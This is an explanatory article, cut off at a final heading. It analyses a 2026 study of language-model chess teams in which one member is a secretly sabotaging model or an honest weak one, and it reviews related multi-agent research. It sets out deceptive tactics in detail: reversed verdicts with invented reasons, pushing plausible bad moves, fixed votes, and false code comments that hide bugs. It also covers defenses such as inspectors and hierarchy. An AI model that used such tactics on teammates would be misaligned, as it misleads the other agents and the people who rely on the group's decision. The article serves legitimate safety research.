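# Sabotage versus incompetence in teams of chess-playing language models

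## How a team of language models chooses a chess move

Developers increasingly run language models, the programs behind chatbots, in teams. The members of a team read the same problem, comment on one another's answers and choose one, often by vote. This discussion can correct a single model's mistakes, but it also lets one bad member affect the whole team's decision. That member may be sabotaging the team, or it may be honest but bad at the task.

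*GAMBIT* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) compares sabotage with incompetence in chess. The researchers, at Ghent University, set up a team of four language models that chooses its moves by discussion and vote, then replaced one member and measured how much worse the team played. In some games the replacement was a *saboteur*, which secretly argues and votes for weak moves. In others, a *weak player*, an honest member with near-random chess ability, replaced a competent one. *GAMBIT* calls them the imposter and the dummy. The saboteur worsened the team's play about three times as much as the weak player did, and this difference has more than one possible explanation.

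It is hard to tell from a single bad move whether sabotage or incompetence produced it. Suppose a member recommends putting a knight on a square where the opponent can take it for free. A saboteur might recommend the move for that reason, and a weak player because it overlooked the capture. Both will describe the move as a good one. Competent, honest players make such errors too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model that fills the honest seats in the Ghent team, made nine errors that each lost the equivalent of four pawns or more in 20 games it played alone. A saboteur can also hide to some extent. The Ghent saboteur passes over the worst move on offer and recommends one it can plausibly argue for.

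Over many games, a saboteur might affect the team's results differently from a weak player. A weak player choosing among four moves more or less at random will pick the best one about a quarter of the time, while a saboteur consistently favors bad moves and writes its arguments to persuade the others to play them. If that difference matters, a team with a saboteur should end its games in worse positions than a team with a weak player, by more than luck would explain. If all that matters is that the team has lost one competent member, the two teams should do about equally badly.

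### What a bad move costs

The comparison needs a measure of harm that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that counting how often the team follows the saboteur does not measure harm, because a saboteur could gain influence by recommending good moves. Chess engines can provide a suitable measure, since they search through the possible continuations of a position and score where they lead. The Ghent experiment uses version 16 of the open-source engine Stockfish, searches to a depth of 18 half-moves (a half-move is one player's move), and treats the scores as near-perfect. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a Stockfish rating of 3652 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026, well beyond human strength.

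Stockfish scores positions in *centipawns*, hundredths of the value of a pawn. A score of +100 means an advantage worth roughly one pawn, and +300 roughly a knight or a bishop. The *centipawn loss* of a move is the score of the best candidate minus the score of the chosen move. If the best candidate would leave the team at +80 and the team plays a move that leaves it at −70, the loss is 80 − (−70) = 150 centipawns, or one and a half pawns.

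How much those 150 centipawns matter depends on the position. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, use a formula from the online platform Lichess that turns a score of $c$ centipawns into a percentage chance of winning:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right)$$

By this formula, the move in the example lowers the team's chances from 57% to 44%. A move that takes the team from +700 to +550 also loses 150 centipawns, but it lowers the team's chances only from 93% to 88%. Both moves have the same effect on average centipawn loss.

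The definition of *blunder* also varies. Le Mercier and colleagues use the word for any loss of 400 centipawns or more, a threshold they say is their own convention. Kolasani and colleagues follow a version of the Lichess definition, in which a blunder is a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. A move that lowers the evaluation from +1000 to +600 centipawns is a blunder under the first definition but falls far short of one under the second.

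The main outcome in the Ghent experiment is the *final score*, which is the engine's evaluation of the last position of a game, in centipawns, from the team's side. The authors cap it at ±1,000, and a team at −1,000 has in effect lost. The final score reflects everything that happened in the game, including the opponent's mistakes, so it is a cruder measure than the loss on each move but closer to what a chess player cares about. On the advice of a chess expert, the authors treat 100 centipawns as the smallest difference in final score worth attention.

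*Elo* ratings measure players instead of moves. The difference between two ratings gives the share of points a player can expect, with a draw worth half a point. For a player rated $R$ facing an opponent rated $R_o$, the expected share is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_o - R)/400}}$$

so that equal players expect 50% and a player 400 points ahead expects about 91%. Stockfish can play below its strength at a chosen Elo. The Ghent authors use two settings, 1320, which they equate with an intermediate club player, and 2200, a player of national level.

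Elo ratings from different sources are hard to compare because each depends on the opponents and the scale. For example, two ratings of QUEEN differ by 343 points. QUEEN is a small language model that its Princeton developers coupled to a chess network so that it could explain its moves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates it at 2697, close to the median grandmaster on Lichess. *CHSM8* (2026) rates it at 2354, based on 200 games against a weakened Stockfish.

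### One turn in the Ghent experiment

Each game begins from a known opening, which a program draws from a list of 1,884. The draw is the same for every kind of team, so game 7 with a saboteur starts from the same position as game 7 with a weak player. Each side then plays 20 moves, not counting turns with only one legal move. The opponent is Stockfish at Elo 2200.

On the team's turn, Stockfish at full strength first lists its 20 best moves. A program then picks up to four of them, one from each of four grades (best, decent, mediocre and worst), and shuffles them so that their order doesn't reveal their grades. Across the experiment, the median loss was 32 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) for a decent move, 59 for a mediocre one and 514 for a worst one, which can be enough to decide the game.

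The team has four members, with the names Aria, Bastien, Clara and Dmitri, and it deliberates in three phases.

1. Each member analyses one candidate. It labels the move good, decent, mediocre, bad or terrible, and writes a justification.
2. Each member reads all four analyses, along with the position that every candidate would lead to, and recommends a move to the others.
3. Each member casts a first and a second vote. The move with the most first votes wins. If two members back one move and two back another, second votes break the tie, and if those are level as well, the program picks at random.

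This takes twelve calls to the language model for one chess move.

The members see the current position and the current candidates, but no earlier turns. Kolasani and colleagues also withhold the history, because they think a machine should be able to find the best move from the board alone. That is reasonable for chess, but in a study of bad teammates it removes evidence a human team would use, since nobody can notice that Clara has given terrible advice five times running. In the games with the weak player and with the early version of the saboteur, the program also draws a new member to replace on every turn, so Clara's record would be of little use anyway.

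A weak player goes through the same three phases as the other players, under the same instructions. It is xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, in the version that answers without first reasoning at length.

A saboteur's turn has more steps and brings the number of calls to fifteen. The saboteur first writes an honest analysis of its assigned candidate, which the others never see. It then publishes the opposite verdict with an invented justification. Next it chooses the move it will argue for on this turn, called the *pushed move*. In the second phase it argues for that move, usually by agreeing with a teammate on some point and building its case from there. In the third phase it always votes for the pushed move.

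### How well language models play alone

This setup is informative only if the honest members can play chess, and until recently most language models could not. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Only reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored above 50%. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and the others won less than 1%. The models without reasoning forfeited 72% of their games because they could not give a legal move in the required format, so most of their failures had little to do with strategy. Against a real engine, the best model rated, OpenAI's o3 at its low setting, reached an Elo of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player there.

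Other tests of that generation gave similar results. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) sets 100 new positions, each with a single best move. At its release in December 2025, no model solved as many as 40% of them, while the two best of five human players solved 75% of a sample of 20.

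Newer models are much stronger, though they differ widely in strength. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) matched the leading models of February 2026 against one another, 40 games per pair, without giving them a list of legal moves. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash finished about 300 rating points ahead of o3, in third place, and more than 1,000 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The scale sets the lowest model at zero, so these are not human ratings. The models were about level in the opening, but the weaker ones fell behind in the middlegame and attempted more illegal moves as the game went on.

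Bhaskar and colleagues supply figures on a human scale. In full games against eight engines in October 2026, they rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071, against 2470 for the median FIDE Master, a title two ranks below grandmaster. Each model played only 32 games. By the standard formula for the error of an Elo estimate, that leaves a margin of at least 120 points either way, so the order of the two models is not secure. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first choice avoided a serious error 89% of the time. (A serious error here means a drop of ten points or more in the expected win rate.)

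A member of the Ghent team has an easier job than any of these players. It chooses from a list of legal moves that always includes the best one, so it does not have to search the thirty or so moves that a typical position allows. Playing alone from such a list, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the engine's top move on 71% of its turns, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

A player who cannot tell the candidates apart can still play badly when choosing from the list. If we treat the median losses above as averages, a player choosing at random among the four candidates loses about (0 + 32 + 59 + 514) / 4 ≈ 150 centipawns a turn, or some 3,000 over 20 turns. Le Mercier and colleagues saw roughly this result when they screened models for the experiment by having each play 20 games alone, choosing from the list.

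| Player | Stockfish set to Elo | Median final score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1320 | −1000 | −984.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1320 | −1000 | −991.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 1320 | −1000 | −963.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 1320 | −1000 | −956.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1320 | −1000 | −898.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1320 | −989.5 | −819.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 1320 | +30 | +84.2 |
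| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 2200 | −468.5 | −437.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2200 | 0 | −7.8 |

By the paper's count, only two of eight configurations scored above the floor, where a model does no better than random choice. The reasoning version of Grok played about evenly with the club-level opponent but lost badly to the stronger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Stockfish at 2200. Its open-play rating of 2201 is close to that figure only by coincidence, since the two numbers come from different scales and tasks.

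The screening determined which model played which role. Grok without reasoning, which barely differs from random choice in the table, became the weak player, and Gemini became the competent one. The opponent was set to 2200 because Gemini finishes around zero at that level, so the final score can show whether play gets better or worse. Four copies of Grok without reasoning, deliberating as a team, still finished at −1000, the lowest possible score, so a saboteur among them could not have lowered it.

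## Three views of what does the damage: deception, wrong arguments or the team's structure

One explanation of the Ghent result, the *deception view*, is that a saboteur harms the team more than a weak player does because it chooses its moves and arguments to deceive its teammates. Intent matters less in two other explanations. On the *argument view*, a wrong argument harms a group equally whoever makes it, so a saboteur does more harm only if it makes more wrong arguments, or more convincing ones. On the *structure view*, the harm done by a bad member, malicious or not, depends mainly on who talks to whom, who checks whose answers and who makes the final decision. The evidence for the argument and structure views comes from quizzes, programming and similar tasks, not from chess.

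### Honest members who argue for wrong answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied debates in which nobody lies. Groups of three language models answered 100 questions from each of three tests: common-sense multiple choice (CommonSenseQA), multiple choice on academic subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each model first answered alone and gave its reasons. In each of two further rounds, it read the others' answers and reasons, then answered again. The researchers compared the majority answers before and after the debate and averaged the results over five random seeds.

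The three models differed widely in ability. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 56%, and Mistral-7B 34%. Wynn and colleagues tried ten combinations of the models on each of the three tests. Accuracy fell during the debate in 21 of the 30 cases and rose in nine. All ten groups got worse on the common-sense questions, while six improved in mathematics. The largest drop was 12 points on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%.

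The groups most like the Ghent team have one weak member and a stronger majority. This table shows their accuracy in percent before and after the debate, alongside that of groups without the weak member.

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-minis | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-minis, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
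| Three Llamas | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Replacing one of the three Llamas with a Mistral lowered the group's MMLU score by 9.8 points before any debate and by 14.2 points after it. The debate also widened the loss on the other two tests, from about 5 points to 8.4. Some of the harm came from the weak model's vote alone, and the discussion added to it, which fits the view that wrong arguments do the damage. The same replacement among GPT-4o-minis lowered scores by at most 2.4 points after the debate, which is within the statistical error. The GPT-4o-mini groups are probably the better guide to the Ghent team, because its honest members play chess so much better than the weak player.

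Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that more changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it. In a further test, they promised the models a fixed payoff for every correct answer, to make them favor accuracy over agreement. This did not significantly reduce the right-to-wrong changes, and in many cases their number went up.

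It is hard to tell how much of this harm the arguments themselves caused. Members see one another's answers as well as their reasons, so some may simply follow the majority. The prompt also asks every member for an updated answer, which could lead some to change their answers regardless of what the others wrote.

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) scripted the peers in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, so the peers had no intentions. The model under test first answers a question alone. A program then presents the question again as a round in a quiz contest, along with other contestants' answers, which the program chooses to agree or disagree with the model's own. The contest also has a history in which the other contestants have agreed with the model on anything from none to all of the earlier questions. The researchers used 3,000 questions and five small open models from the Qwen and Llama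 families.

Peers can help a model by correcting its errors and harm it by overturning its right answers. Suppose a model is right on a share $p$ of the questions when alone. Under pressure it keeps a share $R$ of its right answers and corrects a share $U$ of its wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

$$A' = pR + (1-p)U$$

For example, a model that starts at 60% accuracy, keeps 70% of its right answers and corrects 35% of its wrong ones ends at 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 56%. Song and colleagues found that the losses typically outweighed the gains. The formula also implies that discussion is riskier for good players, who have more right answers to lose and fewer errors to correct.

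The effect depended on which wrong answer the peers chose. When they backed the wrong option that the model itself found most plausible, its rate of keeping right answers was 31.7 points lower than when they agreed with it. When they backed the least plausible option, the rate was 23.4 points lower. A saboteur can look for tempting wrong moves on purpose. In this experiment, however, a program with no intentions picked the options, and on the argument view an honest player that fell for the same moves would do the same harm.

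Trust in peers increased the damage. When its peers backed the most plausible wrong option, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if they had always disagreed with it before, but only 54.0% if they had always agreed. Members of the Ghent team don't see earlier turns, so neither a saboteur nor a weak player can build up trust this way.

Weak contributions can lower a group's results even without a debate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, proposed having several models each write an answer and another model merge them, to draw on their different strengths. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, compared a mixture of six models with six answers from the best of the six. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4, the mixture had a win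 rate of 59.1%, the repeated best model 65.7%, and the best model alone 53.1%. The weaker members therefore reduced the benefit of teamwork but didn't cancel it. In another test, the researchers merged 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was equally good, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was 5% worse.

Groups can also go wrong when all their members are equally capable. Psychologists study this in human groups with *hidden profile* tasks. In these tasks, the facts that every member knows favor a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only if members share the facts that they hold individually. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on such tasks in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*. Groups found the right option 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single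 agents with all the facts.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2026 with groups of four that included no saboteurs, and only one member of each group had the decisive fact. Over 400 rounds per model, most models' groups chose correctly about 17% to 36% of the time. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time. An individual with all the facts was right almost every time.

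Less information is hidden in chess, because every member of the Ghent team sees the whole board. But each candidate move has only one analyst in the first phase. If that analyst is the saboteur or the weak player, its teammates start with only an unreliable report on that move.

Other experiments from 2026 suggest that results depend on how closely members must work together. In one, Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum and peer review of their findings. According to *Notes on Patterns and Problems in Emerging Multiagent*, a forum post on this work, these agents hardly depended on one another, and coordination became much harder when agents had to rely on each other. Groups that had to build a text-based fantasy game together produced bad games whether Anthropic told them to form their own teams, suggested which teams to form, or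 put a single agent in charge.

In a separate study of simulated consultancies and software teams, Anthropic found that groups reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Honest members therefore don't guarantee a good joint result. This supports the structure view as much as the argument view, although the failed games show that a leader doesn't always help.

### The arrangement of the team

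*System Level Safety Evaluations* describes a way of testing a decision process instead of the agents in it. A toy experiment tested whether a democratic vote would still lead to good choices when several saboteurs coordinated against it, regardless of which agents cast the honest ballots. If the structure view is right, this kind of test matters most.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested structure more systematically by comparing six existing multi-agent systems, two for each of three structures. In a *linear* system, work passes down a chain, for example from a programmer to a tester. In a *flat* system, members talk as equals. In a *hierarchical* system, one agent has authority over the others, such as a judge who decides between two debaters. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps,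 translation, and choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

The researchers made one member of each system faulty in one of two ways. The first method turns the member into a saboteur by rewriting its instructions so that it does its usual job but slips in errors the others are unlikely to notice. The second leaves the member honest but alters its messages before the others receive them, by default putting errors into 20% of the lines or sentences in every message. The table shows how many points performance fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

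| Structure | GPT-3.5, saboteur | GPT-3.5, injected errors | GPT-4o, saboteur | GPT-4o, injected errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

The linear systems lost between 2.7 and 6.1 times as much as the hierarchical ones, whichever model and fault were used. Whether the fault was a saboteur or injected errors mattered less. Averaged over the tasks, a saboteur never caused twice as much loss as injected errors in the same structure, and it caused less in the flat systems built on GPT-3.5.

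Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. They also ran a test close to the Ghent setup, with four agents on the arithmetic task. When all four exchanged answers as equals, accuracy fell from 28% to 20% with a saboteur and to 16% with injected errors. When one agent led three workers, accuracy fell from 36% to 30% with a saboteur and to 28% with injected errors. The task has only 50 questions, so each drop is between three and six questions.

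The two kinds of fault differed in amount and severity, so these results do not show that malice makes little difference. The researchers could control how many errors they injected, but not how many a saboteur made. When they told GPT-3.5 saboteurs to put syntax errors into 20% of their lines of code, the average was 1.6%. When they asked for 40%, the average was 9.5%, with one case as high as 90%. Working alone, with no teammate to respond to the faults, a GPT-3.5 saboteur scored 26 points below normal, while an honest agent with injected errors scored 16 points below.

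The comparison of structures also has a weakness, because it includes only two systems for each structure, and they differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents as well. Huang and colleagues could also repair a system by changing its procedures, which helps the structure view. In a linear programming team, a saboteur reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%, and injected errors reduced it to 40.9%. The researchers then told every member to challenge doubtful messages, and added an inspector that intercepts and corrects messages. Accuracy recovered to 75.0% with the saboteur and 73.8% with injected errors, so the remedy worked about equally well against both.

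Osimi and Khoriaty (2025), in *Evaluating Collaborative AI Performance Subject to Sabotage*, found that simple saboteurs barely harm a well-organized team. They wanted to study software teams, but technical problems kept them from using their planned programming benchmark, so their main results come from multiple-choice school science questions. Copies of GPT-4o-mini spoke in random order for two rounds, and their last answers counted as votes. The saboteurs had instructions to persuade the team to choose a wrong answer. A single model scored 90% and an honest pair 92%. As long as honest members outnumbered saboteurs, even by one, accuracy fell by no more than six points.

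By that standard, a Ghent team with three competent members and one saboteur should be fairly safe, but the science questions were easy. Honest members that are right nine times in ten will usually agree, so a saboteur has to break up a majority that already has the right answer. The Ghent team's honest members pick the best chess move on only 71% of their turns when they play alone, so they probably start out divided more often.

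### What deception adds

Supporters of the deception view can reply that some of these saboteurs performed poorly. Huang and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 saboteurs gradually lost track of their instructions and complied when other agents asked them to correct their errors. GPT-4o follows instructions better, and its saboteurs lowered the team's performance by 18.2 points on average, against 11.3 for injected errors. With GPT-3.5 the figures were 11.4 and 12.1. This could mean that sabotage becomes more harmful than accidental error as models improve, but Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B does not fit the pattern well. Saboteurs did far more damage than injected errors in its linear systems (61.9 points against 35.1), but far less in its hierarchical systems (9.2 against 20.5).

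Unlike an agent that errs by accident, a saboteur can also cover up its errors. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the other agents noticed a bug in some code. When the faulty line had a comment with the false claim that the bug was gone, all six systems accepted the line.

Injected errors sometimes improved the results. A teammate would notice the obvious new error and ask for a rewrite, which also removed an older bug. The researchers saw improvements in ten combinations of task, system and model when they injected errors, but in only one when they used a saboteur.

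*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It tests deceptive members in a Mixture-of-Agents with two layers of three models, where the second layer reads the first layer's answers and a final model reads the second layer's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, working in this team raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 38.1% to 49.2%. A single deceptive model in the second layer lowered the score to 37.9%, erasing the entire gain.

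Their other experiment comes closer to separating deception from honest error. The group answers 500 hard questions about long texts, each with four options, and the final model has to rely on the others because it cannot see the text. The researchers used two kinds of bad member. A *promoter* gets the same instructions as the honest members but receives a wrong answer in place of the correct one, so it argues for a mistake in good faith. An *opposer* also argues for a wrong answer, but it attacks the right one and may make up evidence. This table shows the group's accuracy in percent with one bad member among the six.

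| Final model | All honest | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 92.4 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4 | 96.4 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0 | 97.6 | 91.8 |

The opposer harmed the group roughly five to ten times as much as the promoter did. This comparison is fairer than the Ghent one in one respect, because both bad members back a wrong answer every time, whereas the Ghent weak player sometimes recommends the best move. The Ghent saboteur resembles the opposer when its assigned candidate is the best move, because it reverses its honest verdict and so attacks the right answer.

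A supporter of the argument view can still object that the opposer makes an additional argument, and that an honest member who attacked the right answer with the same false claims might do just as much harm. Wolf and colleagues also tested a version where each member had only part of the text, and removed the bad member's answer before the final step. Depending on the final model, accuracy rose by 15 or 26 points without the promoter and by 26 or 45 points without the opposer, even though the group also lost that member's part of the text. A sincere mistake can therefore do more damage than the loss of one competent member, and deception makes the damage worse.

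The team's structure mattered here too. With Llama-3.1-70B as the final model, three opposers in the first layer reduced accuracy to 23%. Three opposers in the second layer, where they could read the honest members' answers, reduced it only to 64%. According to Wolf and colleagues, the honest answers made it harder for the opposers to build a deceptive case. One of several defenses they tried sorts the second layer's answers into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. In the most damaging case, this raised accuracy from 44% to 82%.

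Deception is probably harder in chess than in this reading test. The final model had no text to check a false claim against, whereas the honest members of the Ghent team have the board and can work out where each candidate move leads.

### What each view predicts for the chess teams

A simple formula shows where the three views disagree. Suppose the team would play the best move if the bad member had no influence. The average cost of that member per turn, in centipawns, is then

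$$C = \sum_m q(m)\,a(m)\,L(m)$$

Here $q(m)$ is how often the bad member recommends move $m$, $a(m)$ is how often the team plays it as a result, and $L(m)$ is its centipawn loss. The sabotage gap is the loss the saboteur causes minus the loss the weak player causes. It can come from a difference in what the two recommend, $q$, or in how often the team follows their recommendations, $a$.

If the deception view is right, the saboteur has a higher $a$ than the weak player for the same move, because it knows what is wrong with the move and can draw attention away from the flaw, while the weak player may leave it easy to see. The sabotage gap should then remain even if the weak player recommends equally bad moves. The gap should shrink if the team knows that one of its members may be a saboteur, provided the warning leads the honest members to check the right claims.

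The argument view attributes the gap between the saboteur and the weak player to $q$ and to the quality of their arguments. The weak player does no harm when it happens to recommend the best move. On this view, an honest member that recommended the saboteur's moves and defended them equally well should hurt the team just as much. If it did less harm, some other effect of deception would have to explain the difference.

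If the structure view is right, the team's rules largely determine $a$ for both kinds of bad member. With three competent members against one, both kinds should do fairly little harm, and the difference between the two should be small. Changing the rules, for example by having a leader decide or an inspector check each analysis, should reduce the harm from both kinds by more than replacing the saboteur with a weak player does.

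In the Ghent games, the saboteur hurt the team about three times as much as the weak player did under the same rules. When Huang and colleagues averaged over their tasks, the ratio of harm from a saboteur to harm from injected errors was smaller than that in all three of their structures. The ratio could be larger on single tasks. When GPT-4o judged chatbot answers, for example, a saboteur lowered the score by 11.9 points and injected errors lowered it by 3.0. If the Ghent difference holds up, the kind of bad member matters a good deal even when the structure stays the same. The structure could still determine how much harm each kind does, but a comparison under a single set of rules cannot test that.

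The threefold difference is consistent with both the deception view and the argument view. The Ghent saboteur differs from the weak player in the moves it recommends and in how it argues for them, and either difference could produce the gap.

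## Do the saboteur and the weak player differ only in intent?

In the games that Le Mercier and colleagues ran, the *plain team*, whose four members are competent, honest and unaware that saboteurs exist, had a median final score of +198 centipawns. With a weak player in one seat the median was +91, and with the *first saboteur*, the early version, it was −116. The weak player therefore lowered the median by 107 centipawns and the saboteur lowered it by 314, about three times as much. The difference between these two reductions, 207 centipawns, is the sabotage gap.

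The researchers attribute this gap to deception. They use the weak player as a control to measure how much a team's performance suffers when one member plays much worse than the rest. Any further harm from the saboteur should then be due to deception. This reasoning holds only if the saboteur and the weak player differ in nothing but intent.

The saboteur and the weak player differ in ability as well as intent. The researchers made the saboteur by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a different task, and the weak player by replacing Gemini with a weaker model that kept the original task. Each is a fairly clean comparison with the plain team. But the sabotage gap compares the saboteur with the weak player, so it reflects differences in both ability and intent.

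Comparing these two members makes sense for someone who runs a team of models and only wants to know whether a competent saboteur is a bigger worry than an honest but weak player. The comparison does not justify the further claim that the 207 centipawns measure deception.

### How weak is the weak player?

Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning was chosen as the weak player because it seemed to play no better than chance. Its median final score in 20 solo games was −1000, the same as for random play, and its mean was nearly the same (−956.5 against −984.3).

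The scores may look close only because they stop at −1000. A median of −1000 means that at least 11 of the 20 games ended there, and those games show that the player lost badly but not by how much. By the rough estimate given earlier, a random chooser loses about 3,000 centipawns in 20 turns. A player that made half as many mistakes would still lose about 1,500, and would also finish at or near −1000 unless the opponent gave much of it back. Grok could therefore be a good deal better than random and still get a similar score. The 28-centipawn difference between the means could easily be luck, so it doesn't settle whether Grok is better.

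Measuring how often Grok picks the best move would be a more sensitive test, because it would avoid a floor effect. Le Mercier and colleagues report this rate for Gemini (71%) but not for Grok.

We can't infer how well Grok plays in a team from even an exact measure of its solo play, because in a team it gets help. Before it recommends a move, it reads three Gemini members' assessments of the other candidates, and before it votes, it reads their recommendations. A player who knows nothing about chess can do quite well by copying them. Grok's votes in the team may therefore be much better than "near-random", which describes only its solo play.

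The paper also gives two ratings for the opponent in the weak-player games, Elo 1320 in the appendix that describes Grok and 2200 in the results tables and a sample game. If 1320 were right, the weak player's team would have had a much easier opponent than the saboteur's, and the comparison would not be valid. The 1320 figure is probably an error, because a team with three Geminis should finish well above +91 against a club-level opponent.

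### What else differs

The table compares the weak player with the first saboteur.

| | Weak player | First saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, like its teammates |
| Chess strength alone | Loses badly at Elo 1320 | About even at Elo 2200 |
| Thinking before it writes | None | More than its honest teammates |
| How it sees the board | A grid of characters | One line of chess notation |
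| Candidate it analyses first | Any | Always the best or the decent one |
| Verdict it publishes | Its own | The opposite of its own |
| Final vote | Free | Fixed in advance |
| Direction of its errors | Scattered | Away from the best move |

Some of these differences follow from the roles, since a saboteur has to publish false verdicts and a weak player has to lack skill. The researchers chose the others, and several of those choices favor the saboteur.

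The saboteur also reasons more than its honest teammates. The researchers can set how much Gemini reasons before it answers, and they run honest members at the low setting. The saboteur runs at medium when it invents its justification, which raises the average thinking in a turn from 4,200 to 5,600 tokens (word fragments). Le Mercier and colleagues consider this fair because the saboteur has to judge the position and deceive at the same time.

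The choice of candidate probably matters more. In the first phase, the program always gives the saboteur the best or the decent candidate, so that its reversed verdict makes a good move look bad. The researchers chose this because praising a bad candidate never worked. The weak player has no such rule, so it can use its turn to misjudge the worst move on the list, where a mistake may not matter.

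The saboteur also gains an advantage by always voting for the move it pushed, regardless of the discussion. An honest member can change its mind after reading the other members' messages, and a weak player has good reason to. The Ghent comparison counts any loss from the saboteur's fixed vote as deception, although an honest but stubborn member would cause the same loss.

Differences in fluency are harder to judge. In one sample message, the weak player calls a pawn move a catastrophic blunder because it leaves a knight without protection, which reads much like its teammates' messages. But in another game, a teammate pointed out that the weak player had misstated the positions of a bishop and a queen, an error anyone can catch by looking at the board. Honest Gemini members also misread the board at times, though presumably less often. A saboteur that knows where the pieces stand can make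 claims that take longer to check, such as that a pawn will become weak in an endgame many moves away.

Finally, Le Mercier and colleagues searched hundreds of saboteur prompts for the most damaging ones, but they did not search for the most harmful kind of honest incompetence. Their search produced the *evolved saboteur*, the later version, which had a median final score of −284.5. Comparing it with the weak player therefore means comparing the result of a search with a single untuned choice.

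### How many bad moves each one recommends

On the argument view, the decisive difference is how often and how badly each member's recommendations are wrong. The first saboteur recommended a less-than-best move on 355 of its 399 turns (89%), and the evolved saboteur did so on 340 of 395 (86%). On the remaining turns they recommended the best move, presumably by mistake, since the saboteur does not see the engine's scores and has to rely on its own judgment.

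Le Mercier and colleagues give no such count for the weak player. A player choosing at random among four candidates would miss the best one 75% of the time, or on about 299 of 399 turns. The true figure could be lower because some turns offer fewer than four candidates and the weak player can copy its teammates. The count should be easy to get from the game logs, which the researchers keep for every game and offer on request.

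Suppose the weak player does miss the best move 75% of the time. The saboteur then makes only about a fifth more bad recommendations than the weak player. If every bad recommendation did equal damage, that difference would be far too small to explain why the saboteur does three times the harm.

The size of the errors makes this more surprising. A random chooser recommends moves that lose about 150 centipawns a turn, according to the earlier estimate from median losses. Most of that loss comes from the worst candidate, which the saboteur usually avoids. If the saboteur chose the decent and mediocre candidates equally often on its 355 bad turns, its recommendations would lose only about 0.89 × (32 + 59) / 2 ≈ 40 centipawns a turn. It sometimes recommends terrible moves, including one that lost 600 centipawns, but it would have to recommend the worst candidate on nearly a quarter of all turns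 to match the random chooser's losses.

So the weak player may well give worse advice than the saboteur and still do less harm, probably because its worst advice is easy to reject. On a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (good), the honest members of the plain team gave the worst candidates an average mark of 1.3, mediocre ones 2.9, decent ones 3.5 and the best ones 4.3. Gemini rarely mistakes a worst move for a good one, but it rates decent moves fairly close to the best. A member that recommends moves in this middle range is more likely to be followed, whether it is sabotaging the team or making honest mistakes.

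If that is what happens, the control fails because it may make plenty of errors but of the wrong kind, whereas the usual worry is that a weak control makes too few. A fair control would need to make the same tempting mistakes as the saboteur.

### Where the intent lies

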